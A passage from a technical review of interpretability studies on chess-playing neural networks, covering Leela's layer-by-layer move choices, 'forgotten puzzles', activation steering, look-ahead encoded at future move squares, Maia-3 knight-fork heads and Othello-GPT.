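The consequences of a move also depend largely on where the piece lands, including whether the opponent can capture it, what it attacks and whether it gives check. A network might collect this information at the destination square because its attention heads already connect that square with the relevant pieces. But a move can also be good because it vacates the origin square, for instance when this opens a line for a rook. The origin might matter more in such positions, and puzzles full of sacrifices may contain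 too few such positions to affect the average.

The puzzles may exaggerate the asymmetry in another way. In most of them the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, so patching that square can disturb information about both moves. Jenner and colleagues repeated the test on the puzzles where the two squares differ. The effects were generally weaker, but the first move's destination still mattered much more than other squares, so the shared square can't be the whole explanation.

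They also measured the effect on the network's estimated probability of winning and found similar results overall. Because the value head has no separate roles for origins and destinations, these results make it less likely that the asymmetry comes only from how the policy head processes the two vectors. But both heads use the same trunk, which might collect information at the destination for the policy head, and the value head might then use it there.

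Some evidence from Maia-3 suggests that information can also flow from the destination to the origin. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026), an exploratory blog post, studies the smallest Maia-3 model on 500 positions where a knight can attack the king and queen at once. Under the logit lens, the forking move's score most often passes a chosen threshold right after the attention step in layer 5. In an example where the knight goes from e4 to f2, one head in that layer gives f2 23.8% of the attention weight used to update the vector at e4, compared with 1.6% if all squares were weighted equally.

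The post doesn't test whether the network needs this transfer. The best move in every position is a knight move, and the head's bias connects squares a knight's move apart, so the head may simply follow how knights move.

The choice of altered positions seems more likely than the other explanations to account for much of the asymmetry in Leela, because it would hide the origin square's role even if the network used both squares equally. Researchers could test this with positions where two rooks can reach the same square, altering the board so that the best destination stays the same but the other rook should move there. The two runs would then differ in which rook should move. If patching the rooks' squares still had little effect, Leela would probably keep even this information at the destination.

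## Which move each layer would play

By the last layer, information about BT4's chosen move is concentrated on the move's two squares, but this doesn't show how well a network would play if it stopped earlier. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of the older Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. This in effect gave them 16 chess players: one that uses the input vectors, 14 that use the vectors after layers 0 to 13, and the complete network, which includes layer 14.

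### A tournament between layers

All 16 played each other, along with another Leela network whose known rating fixed the scale. Each pair played 200 standard openings twice, swapping colours, and each player always chose its most probable legal move. Every player thus had 6,400 games. To shorten them, the chess engine Stockfish ended a game once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns. The Elo ratings rise with every layer, but very unevenly:

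| Vectors given to the policy head | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| After layer 0 | 609 |
| After layer 5 | 993 |
| After layer 10 | 1082 |
| After layer 11 | 1117 |
| After layer 12 | 1356 |
| After layer 13 | 1670 |
| Complete network | 2268 |

The rating climbs by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by 1,186 over the last four. Layer 10 should score about 63% against layer 5, given its 89-point lead. The complete network should score about 97% against layer 13, even though it has only one more layer.

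Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tournament with players that chose moves at random, weighted by the probabilities. The order stayed almost the same, though some middle layers swapped places. They also had the 16 players play on the chess site Lichess. In games of one or two minutes per side, the ratings were 817 for the input, 1071 for layer 5, 1124 for layer 10, 1622 for layer 13 and 2306 for the complete network. These ratings show the same plateau and late jump, but they are less precise, especially for the early layers, because the bots could play only other bots, few of which are weak.

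### Confident early, but about other moves

Leela's network improves with depth mostly by changing its ranking of moves, not by becoming more certain of a ranking formed early. In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the entropy of the move probabilities stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. The early layers concentrate probability about as much as the late ones, but on different moves.

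To compare rankings, Sandmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the complete network ranks three moves A, B, C and a middle layer ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. In Leela, τ is slightly negative in the early layers, stays low through layer 11 and rises sharply from about layer 12. The result is nearly the same when only moves that ranked in the top five at some layer are compared, so changes in the order of very weak moves don't explain it.

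Every depth has exceptions. Early layers typically give the final top move almost no probability, but in some positions they give it more than 60%.

Sandmann and colleagues take the steady entropy as a sign that the early preferences are meaningful. This seems too strong, and playing strength is much better evidence. A head that decodes its input incorrectly can also produce confident outputs, and the lens rescales every layer's vectors before they reach the head, which may help keep the entropy steady.

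### Whether the final head can read earlier layers

In training, the policy head only ever received the output of layer 14, so it may misread earlier layers.

The ratings rise with depth, from 351 at the input to 1082 at layer 10. That rise is far larger than the margins of error, which are at most 17 points, although neighbouring layers on the plateau are too close to separate (layers 7 and 8 have 1028 and 1030). If the head misread the earlier vectors completely, the early layers would all play about equally badly, so it must be getting something useful from those vectors, and more of it as depth increases.

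The plateau in the ratings is partly a limit of the lens, since a layer with a low rating may still have computed a lot. Layer 10 is rated barely higher than layer 5 in the tournament, yet Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's destination square after layer 10 greatly lowers the best move's log odds. The network has clearly computed something important about these puzzles by then, but the policy head can't yet turn that information into better moves, either because of its format or because it isn't on the squares of the first move.

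The late jump is ambiguous for the same reason. Layers 11 to 14 may find better moves, or they may convert what earlier layers found into a form that the policy head can use. The small network in the last layer has a far larger output than those in earlier layers, which fits either explanation. Probably both happen, but the ratings don't show in what proportion.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), by Haoxing Du, is an earlier study of Leela Zero, an open-source convolutional network for Go that also learned to predict the results of its own search. The largest version has 40 blocks, each of which adds its result to a running total held in 256 channels. With a technique similar to the logit lens, Du found channels that keep an interpretable meaning throughout the network. This makes it more plausible that a final head can read earlier stages, at least in networks that keep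 such a running total. The study doesn't include a tournament, and Sandmann and colleagues note that it used the lens only to measure how far predictions diverge.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* also gives evidence that a network's activations at a point on the board don't always describe that point. A Go player may pass, a move that has no point on the board, and Leela Zero stores information about the probability of this move in its activations along the board's top edge. It stores information about who is winning in checkerboard patterns.

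### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In one puzzle that the complete network solves, Black plays a knight from f5 to g3 with check. White has to capture it with the h-pawn, and Black's rook then goes from e6 to h6, giving mate. The table shows which first move the lens prefers at selected layers:

| Vectors from | Preferred move | Its probability | Probability of knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
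| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Layer 0 | Queen takes e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes d2 | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| Layer 5 | Rook takes e5 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| Layer 11 | Knight to g3 | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Complete network | Knight to g3 | 87.6% | 87.6% |

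Once squares have exchanged information, the layers would first play captures, then checks. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a series of increasingly complex chess rules of thumb. One such check, queen to g1, looks forcing but loses the queen.

They suggest that the network favors the rook move at layer 12 because it puts pressure on White's king along the h-file. But the third move of the solution has the same origin and destination. The policy head has outputs only for moves in the current position, so if the vectors at e6 and h6 contain the information that the rook will mate at h6 later, the head may give a high score to moving the rook now. One puzzle can't distinguish between these explanations. A simple test would be to count how often the lens favors the third move of a solution when that move is already legal, compared with similar moves that aren't part of the solution.

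The probabilities develop quite differently in other puzzles. In one, the winning knight check has a probability between 1% and 3% from layer 7 to layer 12, then 24.4% after layer 13 and 65.3% in the output. In another, the correct queen capture already has a probability of 50.5% after layer 0. There is therefore no single layer at which Leela finds its move.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes a middle layer finds the right move but the network's final output is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles where this happens "forgotten puzzles". They tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly best line, and counted a puzzle as solved if a layer found all of the player's moves or gave mate another way. The complete network solved 88.6%. Their figures for a later experiment imply that earlier layers solved roughly 450 of the 1,140 it missed.

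In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen from h3. The probability of this move develops as follows:

| Vectors from | Queen takes f1 |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% |
| Complete network | 5.8% |

The complete network's most probable move is retreating the queen to c8, at 37.0%. The capture and the retreat both start on h3, and queen moves together still have about 69% of the probability in the output, so it is mainly the destination that changes. In another forgotten puzzle, the origin changes too. The probability of a winning rook capture on g7 falls from 82.7% after layer 10 to 31.6% in the output, while that of a king move to f1 rises from 0.3% to 53.0%.

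After layer 0 in the first puzzle, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. The mating move happens to be one of them, so this doesn't show that the layer had found the mate. A layer that gives captures high probability will solve some puzzles without looking ahead, and 15 earlier readings per puzzle provide many chances for this to happen. The 88.3% after layer 12 is harder to dismiss, particularly since cutting one attention weight that carries information about the third move lowers even the small final probability.

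For a larger study, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, which favour tactics that a weak network misses. They also required the complete network, once given the right first move, to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player at some point has less material than at the start. Of the right moves, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, with some being both. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. The unfiltered set gives a fairer comparison because the filters favour sharp positions. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

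In the forgotten puzzles, the network usually switches away from the right move very late. If it stops after the attention step of layer 14, leaving out only that layer's small network, it still solves 63.4% of them. The small network processes each square separately, so in those puzzles the vectors at the origin and destination squares must already have contained whatever it used to lower the right move's score or raise another's.

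In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player better winning chances after the right move than after the move the policy head chose. This comparison requires running the network again on the board after each move, when the tactic is one move shorter, so the two heads may not favour different moves in the original position. It shows that the network can recognise the good position once it arises, which is easier than finding the move that leads to it.

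### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. To measure such preferences, they used terms from an old version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player. For a term c, the preference of a layer is

Δc_layer = Σ_m P_layer(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

If one move improves the player's king safety by 20 points and another worsens it by 10, a layer that gives them probabilities of 25% and 75% has a king-safety preference of 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5. Early and middle layers of Leela favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

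This pattern alone doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues therefore computed, from ordinary positions, the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the complete network's preference for each term. They then pushed the activations along or against that direction:

h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × (direction of length 1)

The best result came from reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. This is a large push, equal to half the average size of the activations. In the 10,000 general puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. When the strength was chosen on half of the puzzles, the share solved in the other half rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7%, or about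 6,200. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

So the final choice depends on something related to caution, and a change just before the last layer is enough to reverse it. But the 71.7% figure makes the effect look more specific to forgetting than it is. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. By the same arithmetic that gives 450 forgotten puzzles, these are about 280 and 240 puzzles, so nearly half of the gain came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. Making a network bolder should help on puzzles in general, because their solutions are often bold. It can also hurt, as the 129 new failures show, and puzzles are a poor guide to how much it would hurt in ordinary games.

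Sandmann and colleagues also found that steering by other, less safety-related terms worked better than steering in random directions, though less consistently. They acknowledge they haven't described how the network implements the preference. It isn't known which features in the last small network lower the sacrifice's score, or whether they act at the sacrifice's origin square, its destination or the squares of the quiet move. Forgetting also appears in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but nobody has repeated the steering on those.

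### What training asked for

Leela learns to predict how often a search visits each move, and that search favours the correct sacrifice in nearly all the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on these puzzles with its original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The failure is therefore one of generalisation. The network applies a preference that presumably works in most training positions to positions where it doesn't.

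They also report that layer 13 is closer to this training target than the complete network in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. That comparison is less informative because they selected puzzles that the complete network fails to solve. Layer 13 has often solved these puzzles, so the selection makes it look better. On puzzles that the complete network solves, the last layer helps the engine find the right move with less search, and it adds 598 Elo points in the tournament. Late layers seem to make revisions that usually help but sometimes discard a winning sacrifice.

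### Knight forks in Maia-3

Maia-3 learned from human games rather than from search, and its layers also differ in what the final head can read from them. In the smallest model, a knight fork of king and queen usually passes the chosen threshold under the logit lens right after the attention step in layer 5. David Litman, who found this, then tested whether layer 5 is simply where good moves become readable. He measured how often other moves first pass the same threshold at that point:

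| Move | Share passing the threshold after attention in layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight attacks king and queen | 92% |
| Same knight move with the queen removed, so only a check | 70% |
| Same knight move with the king elsewhere, so only an attack on the queen | 32% |
| Same knight move attacking neither | 6% |
| The network's second-best move in the original position | 18% |

The second-best moves become readable at many different depths, so layer 5 isn't a general decision point. Being the best move doesn't explain the result for checks either. With the queen gone, the knight check was the network's top choice in only 34% of positions, but about 70% of the checks still passed the threshold at layer 5.

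Litman next removed the output of one attention head at a time in 100 positions. Removing head 5 of layer 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, which cuts its odds by a factor of about 19 if the other scores stay the same. The fork lost first place in 62 positions. Removing any other head in that layer lowered the score by at most 0.14, and the fork lost first place in at most 11 positions. In a post about his software, Litman reports a similar drop of 2.78 for head 5.

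The test that made this head look like a fork detector used only positions that required a knight move. When Litman tried other moves, the head mattered for strong knight moves in general but not for a pawn move that forks the king and queen. He later described its distinctive role as suppressing aimless knight moves. The information that becomes readable after layer 5 is therefore better described as the quality of a knight's move between two squares than as the concept of a fork.

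That fits a policy head that scores pairs of squares. In the original test's example, the attention head passed information from the landing square to the knight's square. The removal experiment shows that the network depends on the attention head's output, but it deletes that output on all 64 squares at once, so it doesn't show that the network depends on this particular transfer.

### Skill level and depth

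Because Maia-3 receives the players' ratings as an input, a researcher can change the strength it imitates without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with a model of 23 million parameters. For 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, he removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. He then computed the average depth of these effects:

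average depth = Σ (layer number × total effect of its heads) / Σ (total effect of its heads)

The average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest rating for knight forks, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures include only positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating.

The average depth can shift to later layers even when the early layers' effect stays the same. Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 7 has an effect of 0.2. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3.25. If the effect in layer 7 grows to 0.8 while the other stays the same, the average becomes 4.86. In the real network, Litman found that one head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect at all ratings, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks. At a rating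 of 2500, those two accounted for 30% of the total effect.

A stronger setting also makes the network more confident in good moves, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the average depth increased even for moves that became less likely. The probability of knight moves that simply lose the knight fell by more than half, yet their average depth rose by 0.32 layers. Greater depth also doesn't seem to correspond to looking more moves ahead, since the shift was about the same for mates in one, two and three.

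Because the measure uses the raw score of one move, it would count a head as influential even if that head raised the scores of all legal moves equally and left the probabilities unchanged. It also covers only attention heads, so it would miss most of the forgetting in Leela, which happens in the last small network.

Both Maia-3 studies are small, single-author projects, and each relies mainly on one model size. Litman mentions initial results from two other sizes that suggest the same pattern for skill and depth.

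He also used the logit lens to check the skill result, finding the layer where a fork's score first exceeds 75% of its final value. That layer is later at higher ratings. But the threshold rises with the final score, so a fork can cross it later just because the deep layers add more to its score. The early layers may make the fork just as readable at 2500 as at 700.

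## How the squares of later moves are encoded

The logit lens converts each layer's activations into a choice of first move, so it can't show what the layer encodes about later moves. Using patching, ablation and probes, Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's middle layers store information about the third move at that move's destination square, and that Leela's choice of first move depends on this information. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has the same main figures as the June 2024 preprint and also repeats the experiments with the value head.

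### Puzzles with one clear line

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses later moves in every position. They wanted positions where the first move is hard to find without them. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a known best line of at least three moves and kept those that met three conditions:

- The weak network gives none of the player's moves more than 10%.
- Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50%.
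- The weak network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Without the second condition, Leela could be following any of many wrong lines, and researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. Without the third, the player's next move would depend on the opponent's reply. Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues reuse these filters and give cut-offs of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, so the selection may have been stricter than the paper states.

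Jenner and colleagues set the cut-offs by looking at sample puzzles, not experimental results, but early results did influence the decision to filter. In a post about the work, Jenner writes that the effects in ordinary tactics puzzles were often small and noisy, and became much cleaner once the team dropped the puzzles a weak network could solve.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the running example, Black's h7 pawn captures on g6. This opens the h-file, so White's rook can mate the king on h8 from h4. The altered position almost certainly adds a pawn on h6, which would block the rook's path to the king, and White would lose the knight for nothing.

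Such a pawn would explain why the largest patching effect moves from h6 to h4 and then to g6 in successive layers. The pawn first changes what Leela computes about a rook check from h4, which then changes its assessment of the sacrifice on g6.

Averaged over all puzzles, patching the third move's destination after layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, compared with 0.55 for the other square with the largest effect. The puzzles were filtered so that the correct move has a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the altered one, so replacing all 64 vectors would lower its log odds by at least about 2.2. An average of 1.88 from a single square is large by comparison, although the total difference in many puzzles may be well above 2.2.

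The effect doesn't appear in every puzzle or on every square of the line. The third move's origin square shows no comparable effect, but as with the first move's origin, patching may miss information that is the same in both positions. The squares of the opponent's reply don't stand out either. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to make a difference. Their evidence therefore concerns the destinations of the player's own later moves.

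### One attention weight in layer 12

If Leela uses the information at h4 to choose the knight move, the network has to copy it to one of that move's squares. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's, in this case from h4 to g6.

Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing is also consistent with this connection, because the third move's destination matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's destination dominates after layer 12.

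In most puzzles, however, cutting this weight has a smaller effect, so the information must also travel by other routes. Cruz found that patching the whole head lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. That was the largest effect of any head in any group of three-move puzzles, but it is well below 1.88.

Smolgen also contributes to the attention scores, but Jenner and colleagues report that the dot product alone is enough to identify the third move's destination. A dot product compares only the vectors of the two squares, so something in h4's own vector must distinguish it from the other squares.

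The attention head also affects Leela's estimate of its winning chances. Disabling it lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it lowered the log odds of the correct move. Another attention head, head 3 in layer 14, mattered more for this estimate.

### What a rook on h4 would do

A player considering the rook move to h4 must also consider what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the piece-movement heads help with this by cutting every connection out of the third move's destination square except the one to that move's origin square. For a rook move, this sets 63 weights to zero in each of the 29 rook heads, about 1,800 in total.

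The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Making the same cuts in the heads for the other piece types, or cutting at a random square, had little effect. The result therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece that will move there, and can't be explained by general damage.

The running example wasn't part of this test because it ends with mate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that continue beyond that move, so that there would be consequences left to compute. They also limited the test to knights, bishops and rooks. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads. They left out kings because few puzzles begin with a king move, and pawns because different heads seem to cover their moves and their captures.

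It is less clear what information the heads carry. They may pass on the consequences of a rook having arrived on h4, or a fact about the present board, that h4 has an open line to the king once the h-pawn is gone. Cutting the connections removes both kinds of information, so it can't show which one the heads carry.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The bilinear probe's accuracy in predicting the third move's destination square mostly rises from layer to layer, reaching 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. On a network with random weights, it reaches 15% (±2 points). The 92% is the accuracy for the destination square, although the abstract describes it as predicting the move.

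The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. The third condition makes the opponent's reply nearly certain, and Leela finds all of the player's moves when it reaches those positions. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move for a layer to encode.

Jenner's first idea was to probe for whole future positions, but the right target was unclear. The network might represent only the most likely future board, the probabilities of several boards, or a separate board for each first move. A single square is a much simpler target. But decoding h4 with a probe doesn't show that Leela represents the position after the first two moves, with the knight gone and Black's pawn on g6.

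### Mostly sacrifices

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing on the first move's destination square, so the set consists mostly of sacrifices or exchanges. The effects in all the experiments were generally much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves have different destinations.

For L12H12, the result reversed in the puzzles with different destinations, where cutting the one weight did less damage than cutting the other 4,095. Cutting the connection from the third move's destination to the second's had an even smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these puzzles. The finding about the single weight therefore applies mainly to lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

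Jenner's informal impression is that these mechanisms are much less common in random positions. He also points out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The 1.88 applies to Leela at its most tactical and is weak evidence of how often Leela relies on later moves during a game.

### When the network plays another move

The original study used only puzzles that Leela solves, so the third move might become readable only because the network has already selected the first. As a partial check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on forgotten puzzles, where the full network does not play the correct first move.

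Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 5,597 were suitable for patching. The later destinations again had unusually large effects in the middle and late layers, but the effects declined after layer 11. This measure differs slightly from the original because it takes the largest effect among the destinations of the third move and all later moves in the line.

Cutting the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 weights together. The probes reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

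The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's low starting probability, which leaves less room for its log odds to fall. The altered positions may also contribute, since they had to lower the log odds by only 1.0 instead of about 2.2.

So Leela can encode the third move of a winning line, and depend on it, without playing the line's first move. However, a puzzle counts as forgotten only if some middle layer ranked that first move highest, so Leela might encode the third move only when a middle layer temporarily chooses the first. Puzzles that no layer solves would be a stricter test, though it would be harder to know which line to look for.

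### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines, using the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues for three and five moves and another 2,200 puzzles for seven. In a group of puzzles where only the first two moves share a destination, the probes become less accurate with each further move, and for the seventh they are only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's destination also has a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of what Leela can consider.

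Accuracy generally peaks at layer 13 and drops sharply in the last layer. Cruz suggests that by then the two output heads no longer need information about later moves. This explanation fits the from-to head, which scores only moves from the present position.

How much a later destination matters depends strongly on which moves share a square. In Cruz's numbering of destinations, the same three patterns can occur at the start of a line or later in it:

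| Pattern in three successive moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last destination | Five-move example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
| 123 | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that just replied | Weak | 11233 |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves, but for the seventh, the first two patterns are about equal. L12H12 appears to follow a similar rule. In 11223 puzzles, it copies information from the fifth move's destination to the destinations of both the first and third moves, so it seems to depend on the pattern rather than on a fixed number of moves ahead.

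The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 should mainly copy from the fifth move's destination, but it copies from the third's. In two groups of seven-move puzzles, it appears to copy information between squares that belong to none of the moves. Cruz also formed the rule from the same puzzles that support it, so the rule needs a test on new ones.

Other heads play a similar role in other kinds of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate. In five-move lines without a mate, L12H17 plays a larger role in copying information from the third move's destination to the first's, but it barely matters in three-move puzzles. L13H3 also contributes in some five-move lines. Sandmann and colleagues found that cutting the corresponding single weight in either of these heads also had an unusually large effect in forgotten puzzles.

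As with the first reply, probes predict the destination of the fourth move, which is the opponent's, with high accuracy. But patching a square that only the opponent uses has no significant direct effect in any group. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to draw on the opponent's likely moves, but the team never tested it systematically.

The probes predict the fourth move less accurately than the fifth, which is odd if accuracy falls with distance. The filters may explain this. They require a nearly forced reply only on the second move, so the opponent may have several reasonable options on the fourth, while the player's fifth move must be one to which Leela assigns at least 50% probability once it reaches that position.

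### Two lines at once

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead, in which a network uses future moves along one line, from search, in which it compares several lines. The original experiments test only for look-ahead. A commenter on the post asked whether Leela examines more than one line in parallel.

Cruz looked for puzzles where Leela assigned a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves. In each line, Leela also had to assign at least 70% to one reply and one third move. The two lines had to use different squares for their first and third moves, and the best line could not end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

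For two candidate lines, A and B, patching the destination of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and patching A's often did the same for B's first move. The network was therefore using information about B's third move even though B was only one of two candidates. L12H12 appeared to copy information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination within each line, but not between them.

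This shows that Leela can represent squares from two lines at the same time, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. When two moves share nearly all the probability, lowering the score of one makes the other more likely because of the softmax, so Leela could get the same result by scoring the two lines independently. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz reports, and Cruz notes that Leela still clearly favoured one of the moves in at least half of the puzzles.

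### Patterns with many conditions

A commenter on Jenner's post doubts that these experiments show even look-ahead, and suggests that Leela may instead have learned to recognise tactics that take several moves to carry out. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, for example that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

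Such a pattern has to include h4, because the tactic works only if the rook can go there safely. Removing the information at h4 would therefore damage pattern recognition just as it would damage look-ahead. The commenter argues that the experiments can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead, even in principle. Any network that reliably solves these puzzles must process the information the solution depends on, and the dispute is about how that information came to be there.

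According to the commenter, look-ahead and pattern recognition differ in how they generalise. A network that looks ahead predicts the moves and then assesses the resulting position, so it should find that a bishop can block the rook's check even if that defence never appeared in its training data. A network that recognises patterns would miss the defence until it had been trained on examples of it.

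Jenner replied that there is a continuous spectrum between the two. At one end, a network learns the sacrifice only for these exact squares. It might next learn the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't leave its file, so g6 isn't really protected. That would also help when another piece captures on g6. More steps like these eventually lead to a general algorithm. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and takes the attention heads as the best evidence that Leela shares some mechanisms across many kinds of position.

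The commenter accepted that Leela has general circuits, such as ones that work out which squares a bishop can reach, but not that these amount to look-ahead. Someone who knows the typical sacrifice on g6 can play it at a glance, after checking that its conditions hold. Calculating an unfamiliar line means going through the moves one after another, and only this kind of calculation would let a network solve deep combinations unlike any it has seen.

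Cruz likewise says the results can't show whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. In either case, Leela's middle layers store information at the destination square of a later move and use it to choose the current one.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

High probe accuracy and a large patching effect at h4 can't show whether the network calculates lines or recognises patterns, because both results are expected under either account. The forgotten puzzles don't settle the question either, because a network can recognise a pattern or calculate a line and still output a different move.

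The attention heads are more informative. If Leela had memorised each tactic separately, it would be surprising for one head to matter across thousands of puzzles with different pieces and squares, or for the same head to serve both the third and the fifth move, so the memorising end of Jenner's spectrum is unlikely. But L12H12 works mainly for mates and for captures of the piece that has just moved, and a general procedure for playing moves forward should apply more widely. The weak effects in 122 puzzles also suggest that the procedure is not general, although a simple recapture may not require looking ahead.

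To separate the accounts further, researchers would need to control what the network has learned. The commenter proposed training a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether the position contains a forced mate. The training examples for mate prediction would leave out one type of mate, but those for choosing moves would include it. A network that looks ahead could still predict this type of mate by following its own moves to the end, but the commenter expected a real network to fail almost completely.

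Jenner expected the mate predictor to succeed if the missing type of mate were narrow, but was less sure about a broad type, such as all mates on the back rank. He thought much would depend on how much computation the two tasks share. If both heads were small additions to the same trunk, the trunk might already represent the unfamiliar mate the same way as familiar ones, in which case the mate predictor would get it right without following any moves. Success would therefore be weaker evidence for look-ahead than failure would be against it.

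Researchers could avoid this problem by removing a defence from all the training data. They could leave out every position where a bishop can block a rook's mating check, while keeping other blocks and other bishop moves, and then test whether the network still sacrifices on g6 when Black has a bishop on d2. The network might generalise only partly. Jenner describes networks that generalise from h4 to the rest of the h-file, or to all rook mates, but no further. The experiment would show how far a particular network generalises, which is more useful than a yes or no. It requires training a new network, whereas Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all worked with existing ones.

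Intervening on the existing network could also help show whether Leela computes what a rook would do on h4 or matches a familiar pattern. The intervention would replace the information that a rook will arrive on h4 with information that a bishop will. If Leela computes what the piece would do, this swap should remove the mate along the h-file and create threats along h4's diagonals. Later layers should respond to those threats even in positions where no familiar tactic involves them. If the swap only made the knight sacrifice less likely, the result would be consistent with Leela matching a pattern that requires a rook on h4.

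## Networks that do not keep one vector per square

The experiments on Leela's later moves work because h4 has its own vector, which a researcher can read, replace or disconnect. Language models trained on game records have one vector per token instead of one per square. They predict the next token from the last vector alone, so that vector has to contain everything the prediction needs about all 64 squares. A probe for one square therefore finds a direction in a vector that all the squares share.

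### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square to enclose one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares besides the one it is named after, and a model given only the move names has to compute those changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions. When they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, the rate was still 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised game records.

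Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, so it doesn't choose moves the way Leela does. Its ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. Its activations can reveal the current board and the legal destinations, but there is no preferred move to look for.

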